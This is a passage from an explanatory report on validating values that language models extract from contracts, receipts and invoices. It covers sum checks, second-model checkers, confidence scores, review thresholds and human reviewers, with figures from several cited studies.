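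The list can also be incomplete. Harris's patterns match dates with the day before the month, so they would miss an American date such as 05/23/1962, and the system would reject the correct answer. The system needs null as an option too, or it will have to choose from the list even when no entry is correct.

A stricter version would ask the model to label every candidate date. For the custody agreement, it would mark 12 March 2019 as the signature date, 1 April as the effective date and 14 February 2022 as the amendment date. Labeling makes it harder to give one date two roles by accident, and a date without a label could point to an omission. Candidate lists help with derived dates only by supplying the dates to calculate from.

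### Testing values against each other

A program can catch some errors only by comparing several values. A contract shouldn't end before it starts, and an amendment that extends the term shouldn't come after the term has ended. The second rule would reject 30 September 2020 as the end date of the custody agreement but accept 31 March 2022.

Receipts allow stricter rules, because the items should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal and tax to the total. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, applied two filters to models' output. The first kept a receipt only if every extracted value occurred in the text, and the second only if the sums also agreed to within 0.5 per cent. The table covers two collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE:

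| Collection and model | Filter | Receipts kept | F1 | Receipts with every field right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORD, Pixtral 12B | None | 100% | 69.0 | 2.0% |
| | Values in text | 83% | 70.3 | 2.4% |
| | Sums agree | 44% | 74.0 | 4.5% |
| CORD, Ministral 8B trained on receipts | None | 100% | 95.7 | 74.0% |
| | Values in text | 100% | 95.7 | 74.0% |
| | Sums agree | 85% | 98.1 | 83.5% |
| SROIE, Ministral 8B trained on receipts | None | 100% | 80.6 | 16.9% |
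| | Values in text | 61.1% | 83.0 | 19.7% |
| | Sums agree | 46.4% | 90.6 | 25.3% |

The benefit of checking the sums is clearest with the trained model, which made at least one error on 26 of every 100 CORD receipts. The check caught 12 of these, missed 14 and rejected three receipts that the model had extracted correctly. Looking for the values in the text had caught none of the 12.

Incorrect extractions can pass because the software fills gaps before it checks the sums. If a model extracts a receipt's items but no total, the software calculates the total from the items, so the two automatically agree. The same would happen if a program calculated a contract's end date and then compared it with the facts it had used. The comparison is useful only when the document states the end date separately, for example in a later amendment. Correct extractions can also fail, because a few receipts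 in these collections contained the shop's own arithmetic mistakes.

Such rules can catch any of the four errors, but only when the error produces a contradiction. If an item is left out of a receipt's extraction, the remaining items no longer add up to the total, but leaving a fund out of the custody agreement's extraction creates no contradiction unless the contract states how many funds there are.

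### Asking a second model

A second model can compare a sentence's meaning with a field's definition, so it could detect that 12 March 2019 is a signature date. It can also search the document again for facts the first model missed. But it can make its own mistakes, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) notes this risk in using a second model to check free-text fields.

The most detailed measurement of those mistakes comes from cardiology. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then compared each claim with five passages from European guidelines. The researchers repeated this three times with each of four search methods, and examined all 606 instances in which the checker rejected a claim:

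| Finding | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| Checker's mistake | 235 | 39% |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Claim from another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the rejected claims were hallucinations. The last category closely resembles a problem with contracts, where a checker given only the original custody agreement would reject the correct end date.

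Many of the instances are repeats, leaving 59 distinct hallucinations. A single run caught 36 to 41 per cent of these, and three runs together caught 71 to 80 per cent. The true shares are probably lower, because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run found.

GPT-5.4 then judged the same 606 instances. It upheld 82 per cent of the true hallucinations but also 48 per cent of the checker's mistakes. Masimov and colleagues call it an independent judge, although it had also written the answers. Its agreement with the checker was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

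The system rewrote claims that the checker rejected, and this rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. In an extraction system, it would therefore be safer to review a value when the checker objects to it than to overwrite it automatically.

#### Detecting errors in financial filings

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can detect hallucinated answers to questions about US company filings. Each question has a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The researchers began with short passages and surrounded them with real filing text, up to 30,000 tokens, placing the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Detection got worse as the text got longer, and models without special training struggled.

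Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used the same material to find out which errors a checking model misses. They generated errors of nine kinds, and the checker's miss rate varied widely:

| Kind of error | Missed by the checker |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong person, company or other entity | 17.6% |
| Error in reasoning | 38.2% |
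| Error like those in the original test | 46.8% |

This is encouraging for dates and amounts, but less so for derivation errors. The overall accuracy of 80.2 per cent is poor because about 89 per cent of the answers were hallucinations, and a checker that rejected everything would have scored higher. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy to 95.6 per cent with a new prompt, but that prompt included the correct answer, which a real checker wouldn't have. They found no link between text length and the miss rate, although the original researchers had.

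A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. When Yadav and Gurugubelli had copies of one model debate each other, false detections of clauses fell by almost half, but errors in content hardly changed.

### Whether confidence predicts errors

A system that can abstain needs some sign of which values are doubtful. It could use the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, the model's stated confidence, or whether repeated extractions agree, but each of these is only weak evidence of whether a value is correct.

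The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested GPT-4o on invoices, while Jin and colleagues tested two newer models on three collections of documents:

| Source of the confidence score | AUC in Kumar's test | AUC in Jin's six tests |
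|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | not tested |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.69 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.74 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Model's signals combined with evidence from the page | 0.93 | 0.91–1.00 |

Repeated runs reveal only errors that change from run to run. If a model misunderstands "effective date", it may return the same wrong date, such as 12 March 2019, in all five runs. In one of Jin's examples, a model gave a page's print time as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 94 per cent. The bank's system estimated an 8 per cent chance that the date was right.

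That system adds evidence from outside the model, such as how sharp the scan is, whether a second model agrees, and whether the value is where that field usually appears on similar pages. The position check is especially useful for catching wrong selections on forms, but it would probably help less with contracts, whose clauses have no fixed place on the page.

Kumar had GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once to fill in each field and once to list whatever values it found. The first reading tends to produce invented values for empty fields and the second tends to leave out inconspicuous ones, so a disagreement between them suggests an error. He reports 99.1 per cent accuracy when the system keeps the most reliable 80 per cent of values. This can't be right, because only 73.3 per cent of all the values were correct, so even a perfect selection of 80 per cent would be at most 73.3/80, or about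 92 per cent, correct. The AUC doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only 267 values.

### Choosing a threshold

Once values have a useful confidence score, a company has to decide how high it must be for a value to go through without review. A higher threshold lets through fewer errors but leaves more work for people. The table applies Jin and colleagues' results for real invoices to 1,000 values, and assumes that a review takes one minute:

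| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate allowed among accepted values | 5% | 10% |
| Coverage (values accepted without review) | 28.1% | 49.4% |
| Wrong values accepted, at most | 14 | 49 |
| Values sent for review | 719 | 506 |
| Review time | 12.0 hours | 8.4 hours |

The looser threshold saves about three and a half hours and lets through up to 35 more errors, or up to one for every six minutes saved. It is worthwhile only if an average error does less harm than the loss of six minutes of a reviewer's time. If the system relied only on the models' stated confidence, it could accept at most 1.6 per cent of these values at the looser threshold.

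The right threshold differs between fields. If a value has a probability p of being correct, accepting it without review makes sense when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a review

A wrong postal address might take 20 minutes to correct, which sets the threshold at 95 per cent. Missing a deadline for stopping a renewal could be as damaging as losing hundreds of hours, so a company may want to check every such deadline.

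The system should also record a doubtful value differently from a null. If it stores null whenever confidence is low, it turns doubtful but correct answers into omissions, and nobody can later tell which fields were really empty.

Jin and colleagues set their thresholds using documents whose correct values they already knew. The error limits hold only if new documents resemble those, so a company that starts receiving a different kind of contract would have to test the threshold again.

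### How well people catch wrong values

Reviewers can let through more errors than the system accepts automatically. The better of Jin's two models got about 46 per cent of the invoice values wrong. The strict threshold would send nearly all of these errors to reviewers, roughly 450 in every 1,000 values. If the reviewers missed 5 per cent of them, about 22 would get through, compared with the 14 accepted automatically.

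There is little evidence on how many errors reviewers would miss. In the cardiology study, a specialist in internal medicine read 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. All five were close to the truth, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Nobody checked the specialist's judgments, so the study doesn't show how many errors a reviewer overlooks. In the Slovak study, pairs of law students agreed on 97 per cent of ordinary verdicts and 95.5 per cent of difficult ones, but they were marking passages themselves rather than checking a model's suggestions.

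A plausible suggestion may make a reviewer less careful. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which readers tended to treat a citation as proof. A reviewer who sees 12 March 2019 beside a genuine quotation from the custody agreement could easily approve it as the effective date, even if it is wrong. None of these studies tested reviewers with planted errors of this kind to see how many they caught.

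The cardiology results suggest directing reviewers to accepted claims that the second model disputed. Of these, 3 of 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 other accepted claims. For a doubtful date, reviewers should also see the field's definition and the other candidate dates, each in the sentence where it appears, so they can tell a signing date from an effective date.

Reviewers who check only the doubtful values will miss the system's confident mistakes. Jin and colleagues note that financial institutions have to check samples of processed items, including those approved automatically, and can use the results to update the system. For contracts, the sample should include null answers and lists of parties, and the reviewer has to read the contract itself to find omissions.
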